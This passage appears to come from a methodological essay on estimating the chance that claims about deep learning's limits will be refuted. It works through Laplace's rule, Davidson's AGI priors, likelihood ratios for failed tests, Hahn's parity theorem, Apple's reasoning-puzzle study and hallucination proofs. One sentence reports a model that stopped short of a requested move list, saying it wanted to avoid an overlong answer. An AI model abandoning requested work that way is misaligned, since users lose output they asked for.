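The result does not depend on the unit of time, because T and t appear only as a ratio. With T = 4 and t = 2, the chance of no success is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so the chance of success is one third. Laplace's rule gives 25% with two-year trials, 29% with one-year trials and 33% with monthly ones.

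If a record of T years contains S successes, Sevilla and Erdil recommend (1 + t/T)⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ for the chance of no successes in the next t years. Suppose three claims on a list about video models have been refuted in four years. Counting each refutation as a success, the chance of no more refutations in the next year is 1.25⁻⁴, or 41%, so the chance of at least one is 59%. This assumes that refutations occur independently and at a steady rate.

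This calculation assumes that the forecaster chose the four years without reference to the refutations. If the period instead starts at the first refutation, it is certain to contain one, so that refutation carries no information. In that case Sevilla and Erdil drop it from the count, which lowers the chance of another within a year to 49%.

### Which years count

T is the length of time for which people have tried to make systems of the relevant kind do the task, not the age of the claim. Publishing a claim doesn't make the task any easier. If developers had already worked on the task for four years when the claim appeared, T is four years and the claim has a two-thirds chance of surviving two more years. A forecaster who counted from publication instead would give the claim no chance of surviving any period at all on the first day, and about a 1% chance of surviving another two years a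 week later. Sevilla and Erdil warn against the rule whenever the record is much shorter than the period one wants to forecast.

The date when attempts began can be unclear. Suppose that language models became good enough in 2022 for a task to be worth attempting, but no laboratory put a team on it until 2024. In late 2026, T could be four years or two, so the chance of success within the next two years is 33% or 50%. A forecaster who can't choose between the dates can average the two probabilities, which gives 42%. If almost nobody has tried, there is almost no record of failed attempts to which the time-invariant rule can be applied, and the forecaster needs another source for the starting probability.

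### Davidson's lower first guess

Tom Davidson ran into a more basic problem when he used Laplace's rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) starts by applying the rule to the years since 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College conference. Anyone who had used the rule that year would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the second figure to 99%.

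Davidson objects that the rule always starts at 50%. People knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a uniform prior leaves that knowledge out. This high starting point also raises later forecasts, because only the record of failure can lower the probability under the rule. Zabell relates that the economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1921, when he asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic.

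The time-invariant rule does not depend on the choice of time unit, but its early estimates are no less optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to think success will take a long time and the record is still short.

Davidson's repair is to choose the chance of success on the first trial instead of accepting 50%. Call this first-trial probability 1/M. In the simplest version the forecaster imagines one success and M − 1 failures before the record starts, which is a beta prior with a = 1 and b = M − 1. After N real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

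1 / (N + M).

Laplace's rule is the special case M = 2. Davidson shows the effect of M by imagining a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller began with a 1/2 chance of rain each day (M = 2), the chance is now 1/12, and if the traveller began with 1/50 (M = 50), it is now 1/60. A run of failures changes a low starting probability less than a high one.

The same repair works for continuous time. Let m be the time within which the forecaster, at the outset, thought success as likely as not, assuming that the task is possible at all. After T years without success, the chance of none in the next t years is

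1 / (1 + t/(T + m)).

With yearly trials, m is M − 1. After four years of failure, a timescale of five years gives an 18% chance of success in the next two years, compared with 33% under the rule without m. At the start, when T is zero, the same timescale gives 29%, compared with 100% under the rule without m.

The timescale can come from a reference class. If a share x of past cases succeeded within k years, then

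m = k × (1 − x)/x.

In the invented class of 60 claims used earlier, 44% fell within two years, so m is about 2.5 years. A new claim from that class therefore has a 44% chance of falling within two years and, if it survives, a 31% chance of falling in the next two.

The timescale m and the elapsed time T must be measured from the same moment. The 2.5 years are the typical life of a claim after publication, so here T is the age of the claim, and T can be zero for a claim published today without giving absurd results. If the forecaster counts T from the start of serious work on the task, m has to be the typical time from that point to success. Otherwise the forecast would count the same years of failure twice or not at all.

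For AGI, Davidson drew on four reference classes, all of which he considers weak evidence. Among 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop, the median time to completion was 75 years. Each year, mathematicians solved about one in 170 of the notable conjectures that were still unsolved. He settled on a yearly first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. His best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020, while Laplace's rule gives 20%.

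A forecaster also has to decide how firmly to hold the first guess. Davidson expresses this as a number of imaginary successes, v, which was 1 in the formulas above. In general, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(M + N/v). If the first guess is 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the chance falls to 1/200 with v = 1, to 1/110 with v = 10, and to 1/1,100 with v = 0.1. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. A value above 1 makes sense when the cases in the class closely resemble one another, because the forecaster then has a good idea of how hard the next one will be. A value below 1 is better for a class that mixes letter counting with open-ended research, since a few years of failure strongly suggest that the claim belongs to the harder group.

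### When one year is not like another

All these formulas assume that each trial has the same unknown chance of success. Davidson admits that this is unrealistic. Success is more likely in a year when developers train a model with ten times as much computation than in a year when they train nothing new. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the approach useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" is or why its chance of success should bear on later ones.

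The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that such forecasts need exchangeability, meaning the order of the outcomes makes no difference to the forecaster. This assumption matters for claims as well as for years. Suppose a scorer followed ten claims for two years each, and the five oldest were refuted while the five newest held up. Laplace's rule gives the next claim a 50% chance of being refuted within two years. But a forecaster who sees the order will suspect that critics have learned to make safer claims, or that the easily refuted claims have all been refuted already, and should estimate less than 50%.

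When trials are counted in years, the formulas imply that the chance of success declines each year, because every failure is evidence that the task is hard. Better models could make the chance rise instead. In the invented class of 60 claims, 23% were overturned in the first year and 27% of the survivors in the second, whereas a timescale of 2.5 years implies 28% and then 22%. With so few claims, the discrepancy could easily be random, but if it appeared in a class of several thousand, the forecaster should stop using a formula in which the chance always declines.

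Davidson's partial answer is to define trials by research inputs instead of calendar time. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. In another, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. After combining these and allowing for a chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI, so his 2021 figures are now more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast.

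A forecaster can do the same for a limit claim by counting doublings of computation, each of which contains about 70 increases of 1%. Suppose the largest training runs doubled four times during the four years in which developers attempted a task. If the forecaster expects four more doublings in the next two years, T and t are both four doublings, and the chance of success is 1/2. If spending stalls and computation doubles only once more, the chance is 1/5. Counting in years gives 1/3 in both cases. This method assumes that computation drives progress on the task, which is more plausible for exam questions than for folding laundry.

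When a task needs several separate advances, success is very unlikely at first, becomes more likely once all of them could be in place, and only later becomes less likely again. Davidson tested such models for AGI, adjusting each so that the total chance of success over the first hundred years stayed the same. His ordinary model gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 5.4% for a model with two independent parts and 6.9% for one with 100. The results are so similar because the models contain no information about how many parts are still missing. For most limit claims, people do know something about that. The simple formula is probably too optimistic in the first years of work on a task that plainly needs several advances.

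### A place for "never"

In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad examined what Laplace's assumption implies about general laws. He imagined an urn containing N balls, each black or white, in which every possible number of black balls is equally likely. Someone draws n balls and they are all black. Before any draw, the chance that all N are black is 1/(N + 1), and the chance that the first n are black is 1/(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that every ball is black, given the draws so far:

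(n + 1) / (N + 1).

If black balls stand for years in which no system does some task, then after ten failures the chance that the first 100 years are all failures is 11/101, or 11%. For the first 1,000 years, it is about 1%. The chance approaches zero as the number of years grows, however long the record of failure so far. The time-invariant rule has the same consequence, because 1/(1 + t/T) also approaches zero as t grows. A forecaster who uses either rule has therefore assumed from the start that some system will eventually do the task, and can't learn from experience that deep learning will never do it.

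According to Zabell, critics treated this as a serious defect in Laplace's approach. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had already accepted the conclusion that no finite experience can make it at all probable that the future will match the past forever. Within a year, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch replied to Broad that the problem came from the prior, and that one should give the general law some probability before looking at any evidence. Zabell adds that giving it none is not neutral, because a probability of zero means being certain that the law is false. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) credits Wrinch and Jeffreys with deriving the odds form of Bayes' rule in 1921.

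Jeffreys' best-known version gives half the probability to the law and spreads the other half uniformly. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that the probability of the law after n confirming cases is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This would be far too generous to sceptics if applied to claims about the limits of deep learning, because ten failed years would raise the probability of "never" from 50% to 92%. Half is a high starting probability for a claim that nobody has proved. The uniform half is also a poor alternative to "never", because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year alone, so ten failures almost rule it out.

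A forecaster can adjust both parts. Let q be the starting probability that the task is impossible for the kind of system in question, and use Davidson's repaired rule, with its timescale m, for the remaining 1 − q. If the task is impossible, T years of failure were certain. If it is possible, they had a probability of m/(m + T). The likelihood ratio is therefore

1 + T/m.

Suppose the timescale is five years and q is 10%, so the odds that the task is impossible start at 1 to 9. Five years of failure have a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. Fifteen years have a ratio of 4, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or 31%.

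The chance that the claim is refuted within the next t years is the remaining probability that the task is possible, multiplied by t/(T + m + t). The results below are for the next two years (t = 2) and a timescale of five years (T = 5).

| Starting q | Years of failure | Probability that the task is impossible | Chance of refutation in the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 28% |
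| 1% | 5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1% | 15 | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 5 | 18% | 14% |
| 10% | 15 | 31% | 6% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 30% | 5 | 46% | 9% |
| 30% | 15 | 63% | 3% |

If the timescale is unrealistically short, failure will look like much stronger evidence than it is. If the forecaster had expected success within a month, five years of failure would have a likelihood ratio of 61 and would raise q from 10% to 87%. In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about his work, Davidson describes the same effect for AGI. If one starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and uses Laplace's rule for the rest, the failures up to 2020 raise that 20% to more than 90%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it rises only to 29%. The lower first-trial probability therefore gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, 6.3% compared with 1.6%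 under Laplace's rule.

The right q depends on how the claim describes the system. "No transformer without outside tools will ever do this" should get a higher q than "no AI will ever do this", because the second claim can fail in more ways. Davidson put the probability that AGI is impossible at 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one. Without a specific argument that the task is impossible, a value between 1% and 10% seems reasonable for most claims about named tasks, though we can't confirm that range by counting past claims.

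For a new claim with a near horizon, the choice of q makes little difference. Raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the chance of refutation within two years by only about three percentage points. The timescale, m, matters far more. With q at 10%, the chance is 40% if m is 2.5 years, 26% if m is five years and 8% if m is 20 years. Most of the time spent choosing a starting probability should therefore go to finding out how long similar tasks took.

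## How much failed tests and mechanistic arguments should count

A starting probability leaves out the evidence specific to a claim. For most limit claims, this evidence is that models have failed at the task and that someone has argued from how the models work that they had to fail. Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Both kinds of evidence usually have ratios much closer to 1 than a reader of the headlines would expect.

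### What a single failure is worth

If a limit is real, models will almost certainly fail a fair test. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how often they would fail if the limit were not real. Even without a real limit, today's models might lack an ability that later models will have, or they might have it but fail because the testers, for example, wrote a poor prompt, withheld tools or allowed too short an answer.

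Suppose a reader is 20% sure that deep learning can never do some task. If it can, the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that today's models still lack the ability, a 25% chance that they have it but a quick test would miss it, and a 15% chance that a quick test would find it. So even if the limit isn't real, a quick test would fail 85% of the time. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.85, or about 1.2, and raises the reader's 20% only to 23%.

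A thorough test would find the ability whenever it was there. Even if the limit weren't real, the test would still have a 60% chance of failing, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 and the reader's 20% rises to 29%. No test of today's models can raise it further, because the ability may belong to models that nobody has built yet. Stronger evidence would have to come from an argument that the ability would have arrived by now if the limit weren't real, or from tests of the next models.

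A failure is also nearly worthless as evidence if testers tried hundreds of problems on a model and published one that it got wrong, because they would probably have found such a problem whether or not the limit is real. A reader who set the starting probability by counting years of failure has already counted the ordinary failures of those years, so only a test that was clearly better than the usual attempts should count as further evidence.

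### Zero successes in n tries

Testers often report that a model failed every time, and how much this rules out depends on the number of tries. If the model succeeds with probability p at each independent try, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to reject any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

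When n is large, p is small, so ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives −np ≈ −3.0, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

One failed attempt does almost nothing to rule out that a model can solve a problem, so giving each model one attempt at Yu Tsumura's 554th problem showed little about any one model.

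A forecaster needs a prior to get the probability that p is low, because the bound alone does not give it. With the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, the chance that p is below x after n failures is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. After one failure, the forecaster can be 95% sure only that p is below 78%. After 25 failures, that limit falls to 11%, almost the same as in the table.

Whichever version a reader uses, the bound covers only the model, prompt and budget tested. Twenty-five answers to one badly worded prompt are hardly any evidence about a better one. A low success rate may also be enough in practice. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 25 times in a row. But if a computer can check the answers, as with puzzles and formal proofs, 100 tries with the same model have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

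### Scores across model generations

Scores from successive models are more informative than one failure, because they are evidence about whether later models are likely to gain the ability. A good example is ARC-AGI-2, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The average person in the foundation's trials scored 60%.

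| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | about 3% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 16% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 77% |

Someone who saw only o3's 3% score could be sure that it was bad at these puzzles, but could not tell whether the next model would score 4% or 40%. By July, there were two scores and so a trend to extend. The odds of solving a task had grown about sixfold in just under three months, and the success rate would reach 50% once they grew a little more than fivefold again. At the same pace, that would have happened in late September. It happened in December, so the forecast was about two and a half months early, which is a small error for a forecast from two points.

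A record of best scores can rise through random variation between models alone, because the best score so far can never fall. That can't explain this rise, since going from 3% to 16% on the test's 120 tasks means solving about 15 more of them. The scores refute a claim that models would stay below the average person on this test. But developers can practise on the public tasks, which are similar to the hidden ones, so a sceptic can still doubt that the models would do as well on puzzles of another kind.

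The best evidence a sceptic can get from testing is a score that stays flat over several generations of models while scores on most other tests rise. Suppose a score stays at zero for four generations. If the limit isn't real and each generation had a 30% chance of making visible progress, the chance of four flat results is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the likelihood ratio is about 4 in favour of a real limit. But the forecaster doesn't know that the chance is 30%, and four flat results are themselves a reason to lower that estimate, which brings the ratio back towards 1.

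### Four kinds of mechanistic argument

A mechanistic argument derives a limit from how a system is built, how it is trained or how it computes. Formal proofs deserve the most weight, if their conditions hold. Next come architectural arguments, which are informal inferences from the design, such as that a network with no way to store and refer to distinct objects cannot plan. They apply to every model of that design, but the step from the design to the failure is often where they go wrong.

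Findings about a trained network's internals rank below these as evidence of a general limit, because they are about one network. In 2023, researchers trained a very small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For a long stretch of training, it got its training examples right and new ones wrong. Then its errors on new examples suddenly fell almost to zero, and the researchers found that it was using trigonometric identities to add. Anyone who had looked inside halfway through training would have found a network that memorised, and might have concluded that such networks can only memorise. The finding is much stronger as evidence against a limit, since one network that has learned a general method is enough to refute the claim that such networks can only memorise.

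Explanations invented after a failure deserve the least weight. People can nearly always think of a reason why a model failed, and nobody would have asked for one if it had succeeded.

This ranking is only a starting point, since a flawless proof about the wrong kind of system is worth less than a modest finding about the right one. Four questions help to decide how much an argument should count:

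- Do its premises describe the system as people use it, with step-by-step reasoning and tools?
- Would it also rule out something that models or humans already do?
- Does it predict other failures, and do they occur?
- Did its author state it before the test?

The second of these is enough to reject some very confident arguments. In BLOG@CACM's *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, the AI researcher Walid Saba argues that nobody can ever automate programming. An AI that writes a program must test it. If the test never finishes, the AI can't tell whether the program or the test is at fault, and a second test to check the first may never finish either. Saba connects this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

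Human programmers can't decide whether an arbitrary program will stop either, but they write programs whose behaviour they understand, and they stop a test that runs too long. Saba would have to show that people can do something here that no computer can. He mentions "human intuition" but doesn't argue that it solves the halting problem. Since his argument would also imply that professional programmers can't do their jobs, its likelihood ratio for the claim that AI will never replace them is 1.

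### A theorem about parity and brackets

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019, published in a journal in 2020), Hahn proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and attention heads will fail at two tasks once the strings are long enough, however well it is trained. The proof assumes that the model answers as soon as it has read the input. One task is Parity, which is deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones. The other is deciding whether the round and square brackets in a string match up correctly.

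An attention head collects information from other positions in the input, giving each a weight. Hahn's strongest result is for hard attention, a simplified version in which a head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the heads in the first layer attend to those and to almost none of the others. After this is repeated for each layer, the output depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. But in Parity, changing any single symbol changes the answer, so the model must get some strings wrong.

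This argument doesn't apply to some other tasks. For example, an attention head can check whether a string consists only of ones by looking for a zero, since a single zero shows that it doesn't.

Real language models use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn shows that if the model's parameters stay fixed, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final internal state by at most a constant divided by n. As strings get longer, those with even and odd numbers of ones therefore become harder to tell apart, and the model's predictions about them approach chance. This limits how good the model's probabilities can be, but it doesn't rule out that the model's best guess is always right. Proving as strong a limit for soft attention as for hard attention would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation.

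Hahn notes that for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that makes no mistakes on shorter strings, so the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence" about practical systems. The paper also excludes models that can take an unlimited number of steps before answering, and most of the later work is about such models.

A model with a chain of thought can solve Parity by writing down, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power such steps add to a transformer.

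| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that shallow circuits of a certain kind can solve |
| Proportional to the logarithm of n | At most the problems a computer can solve with a very small working memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, including Parity |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

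The positive results in the last two rows assume slight changes to the standard design, such as more flexible rescaling of the numbers inside each layer. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as a power of n is probably impractical.

Other researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that soft-attention transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation if they encode positions relative to one another. This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorem that no single transformer can be Turing complete, because the two results rest on different conditions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a transformer that uses very low-precision numbers internally. It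 simulates t steps of a computer by writing a number of tokens proportional to t, and the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the longest computation.

There is still a limit, but it is now on the number of steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that with hard attention, any chain of thought that solves Parity must grow in proportion to the string's length. They also trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 digits and gave them only every second entry of the running count, every third, and so on. The models still performed well with about every third entry, but not with much wider gaps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is always more to gain from more steps. For example, on inputs of length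 n, there are problems that no transformer can solve in n² steps but that some transformer can solve in n²·⁰¹.

Hahn's theorem predicts other failures, and researchers have observed them. Long before reasoning models existed, experimenters had found that transformers struggle to learn Parity on long strings without intermediate steps. In Parity, every symbol matters to the answer. Amiri and colleagues found that this also tends to be true of multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether one point in a network is reachable from another. All three are hard for transformers that answer without intermediate steps. The theorem has one of the best records of any mechanistic argument about deep learning. But in their survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) still call it a central challenge to relate such results to the behaviour of trained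 models.

What a sceptic can infer depends on the system. A sceptic might claim that no language model answering in a single pass will decide the parity of random 1,000-digit strings with at least 90% accuracy by the end of 2028. The theorem and the experiments together justify a likelihood ratio of perhaps 5 to 20 for this claim. The ratio shouldn't be higher, because some theoretical transformers can compute parity exactly without a chain of thought, and a large enough model could handle a fixed length of 1,000 digits.

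The theorem gives almost no support to the claim that models with reasoning steps and tools cannot solve Parity. It is true whether or not they can, so its likelihood ratio for this claim is very close to 1, say between 1 and 1.1. The later proofs and experiments on intermediate steps are evidence against the claim, and a model could refute it by running a one-line program that counts the ones.

### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

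In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), a study of models that write out long chains of thought before answering. They concluded that the leading models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" and fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

The researchers used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others were a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and a block-stacking task. The reasoning models were two settings of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle and size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek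 models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both fell to zero on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point of collapse. Zero successes in 25 tries is consistent with a success rate of up to 11%, so a zero is good evidence that a model was unreliable at that size, but not that it could never succeed.

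*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises several objections. The most damaging is that some of the river crossings have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the crossing is impossible. Every model fails an impossible puzzle whether or not the claimed limit is real, so those results have a likelihood ratio of 1. The objection doesn't affect the smaller crossings or the other three puzzles.

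The objection about output limits is weaker than it first looked. Lawsen initially assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, he revised the estimate to about ten tokens per move and a limit of 12 or 13 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, which takes only about 5,000 tokens. In the revised reply, Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop, and cites one that said it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. A sceptic can fairly answer that a model that doesn't write the requested list has failed the task.

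A calculation in the reply suggests another explanation for the sudden drop. If a model gets each token right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, a list of T tokens is perfect with probability pᵀ. Here is what happens if the model makes one slip per 1,000 tokens, at any size of puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
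| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% |

Accuracy falls sharply between five and nine disks even though the model's ability hasn't changed. This doesn't prove that slips caused Apple's results, and slips alone wouldn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. But we'd expect a small, constant error rate to produce a sharp drop, so the drop alone isn't a sign that reasoning breaks down at some threshold.

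Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from answers of under 5,000 tokens. He acknowledges that there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. Writing the program is also easier than listing the moves, since a short program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and a model may have memorised it. The result still shows why tools matter, because running the program produces the list of moves, and the claim that a product can't solve the puzzle would then be false.

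The study by Shojaee and colleagues is best read as a set of failed tests, with a conclusion about general problem-solving that was added afterwards to explain the collapse. They call the fall in reasoning effort counterintuitive, which suggests that no theory had led them to expect it. Their measure of difficulty, the minimum number of moves, doesn't predict failures well either. Lawsen notes that models may carry out more than 100 Tower of Hanoi moves and yet fail at shorter planning problems. Each Hanoi move is nearly forced, while block-stacking allows many options at every step and the prompt asks for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution.

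A sceptic may infer that the reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably write out long, exact solutions without tools. A likelihood ratio between 5 and 20 is defensible for that claim, because the tests measured it directly and the remaining doubt is about prompts and format. For the claim that models of this kind will never learn to plan in general, the ratio is about 1.05 to 1.3. Even if that limit weren't real, models from the first half of 2025 would quite probably have failed, either because the ability was late or because the test didn't draw it out. A ratio of 1.3 raises a 20% credence in the limit to about 25%.

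### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (November 2025) that five weaknesses of language models persist however large the models become: hallucination (fluent but false answers), poor use of long inputs, unreliable reasoning, errors in using retrieved documents, and weak links between text and images. The claim about hallucination should be the hardest to dispute because formal proofs support it.

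The first proof lists all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the "correct" answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ answers, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The mathematics is sound, but the proof chooses the correct answers to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that any model must be wrong about the capital of France or the side effects of a drug.

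A second theorem extends this to infinitely many wrong answers per model, but its printed proof contains a mistake. To decide which model to contradict on question k, it uses the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction contradicts each model in the list only once, as in the first theorem. This is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on, which contradicts each model infinitely many times. Even a formal proof can contain a mistake, and a reader should allow for one when nobody has checked the proof.

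The third proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a model gave wrong answers about only finitely many programs. Someone could then store the right answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest, which would decide the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many. This proof assumes that the model has to answer yes or no. A very simple program can avoid all errors if it may decline to answer. It runs the program it is asked about for a million steps, replies "it stops" if that program has stopped by then, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Declining to answer isn't hallucination, though Mohsin and colleagues reasonably regard it as a sign of incompleteness.

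These three proofs hold for every architecture and training method, as Mohsin and colleagues point out, so we learn little from them about deep learning in particular. They apply equally to a pocket calculator, to any AI program of the 1980s and, if human thought is computable, to people. They also give no error rate. A model that was wrong about one question in a trillion would satisfy all three theorems, and so would one that was wrong about half of them. The recent models in Queen and Zou's study rarely invented citations, which is consistent with the theorems, and the theorems gave no reason to expect otherwise.

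A fourth result is closer to practice. If a model must learn a large number of unrelated yes-or-no facts whose answers follow no pattern, it can only memorise them, and the number of training examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. This leads to a testable prediction that models will make most of their mistakes on rare facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. But the result assumes that the model works from memory. A system that can look up the birthday only needs to have learned how to search. Mohsin and colleagues argue that such systems still make mistakes because they have limited space for documents and make errors in ranking them. That is an argument about architecture, and engineers can improve both the space and the ranking.

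Their case about reasoning has a more serious gap. They trace the weakness to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text, with no explicit reward for correct reasoning. Language models were originally trained this way. But Shojaee and colleagues, who are themselves skeptical of reasoning models, describe how developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1 added reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check. The argument from the missing reward therefore doesn't apply to those models as it stands. It was also made after researchers had observed the failures it explains. The same is true of much of the rest of the paper, which collects weaknesses that others had already documented.

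A sceptic may treat it as practically certain that no model will ever answer every possible question correctly, so a company that promises an AI that can never be wrong is promising too much. That certainty doesn't extend to claims about useful levels of accuracy. Take the claim that, at the end of 2028, the best model with web search will still get more than 1% of the questions wrong on a named test of short factual questions. The three general proofs have a likelihood ratio of 1 for this claim, because they are equally true of a model that scores 99.9%. The arguments about rare facts and retrieval raise the paper's overall ratio to between 1.05 and 1.3. For a model without search, the argument about memory is stronger, and a ratio of 1.5 to 3 is defensible, depending on how many questions concern facts that seldom appear in the training text.

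## Combining the evidence: two claims worked through

The procedure takes six steps. In this invented example, 75% of comparable claims were refuted within three years, and the new claim is supported by an argument we would be three times as likely to see if the limit were real as if it were not.

1. Write down the refuting result and the horizon, here three years.
2. Choose one or more reference classes, and find what share of their claims fell within the same length of time, here 75%.
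3. Turn the share into odds of refutation. 0.75/0.25 is 3:1.
4. Judge a likelihood ratio for anything that sets the claim apart from the others in its class, and divide the odds by it. Dividing 3:1 by 3 gives 1:1.
5. Turn the odds back into a probability, here 50%.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the lowest and highest figures you could defend, and report those results beside the main one. If the share could be anywhere from 65% to 85% and the ratio from 2 to 4, the range is 32% to 74%.

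Step 4 divides the odds by the ratio because the odds are for refutation, while the ratio measures how far the evidence favours the limit. Step 6 deliberately gives a wide range by pairing the lowest share with the highest ratio and the highest share with the lowest ratio.

The ratio also has to fit the question. If you are asking whether somebody will refute a claim within three years, the ratio must compare claims that survive that long with claims that don't. Most arguments are about whether a task is impossible, but a claim can also survive for three years because progress is slow. Suppose 25% of claims survive, 10% because the task is impossible and 15% because it takes longer. An argument that is three times as probable for an impossible task as for any other is then (10 × 3 + 15 × 1)/25, or 1.8, times as probable for a surviving claim as for a refuted one. Dividing the 3:1 prior odds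 of refutation by 1.8 gives a 62.5% chance of refutation, instead of the 50% you would get by dividing by 3.

### Counting evidence twice

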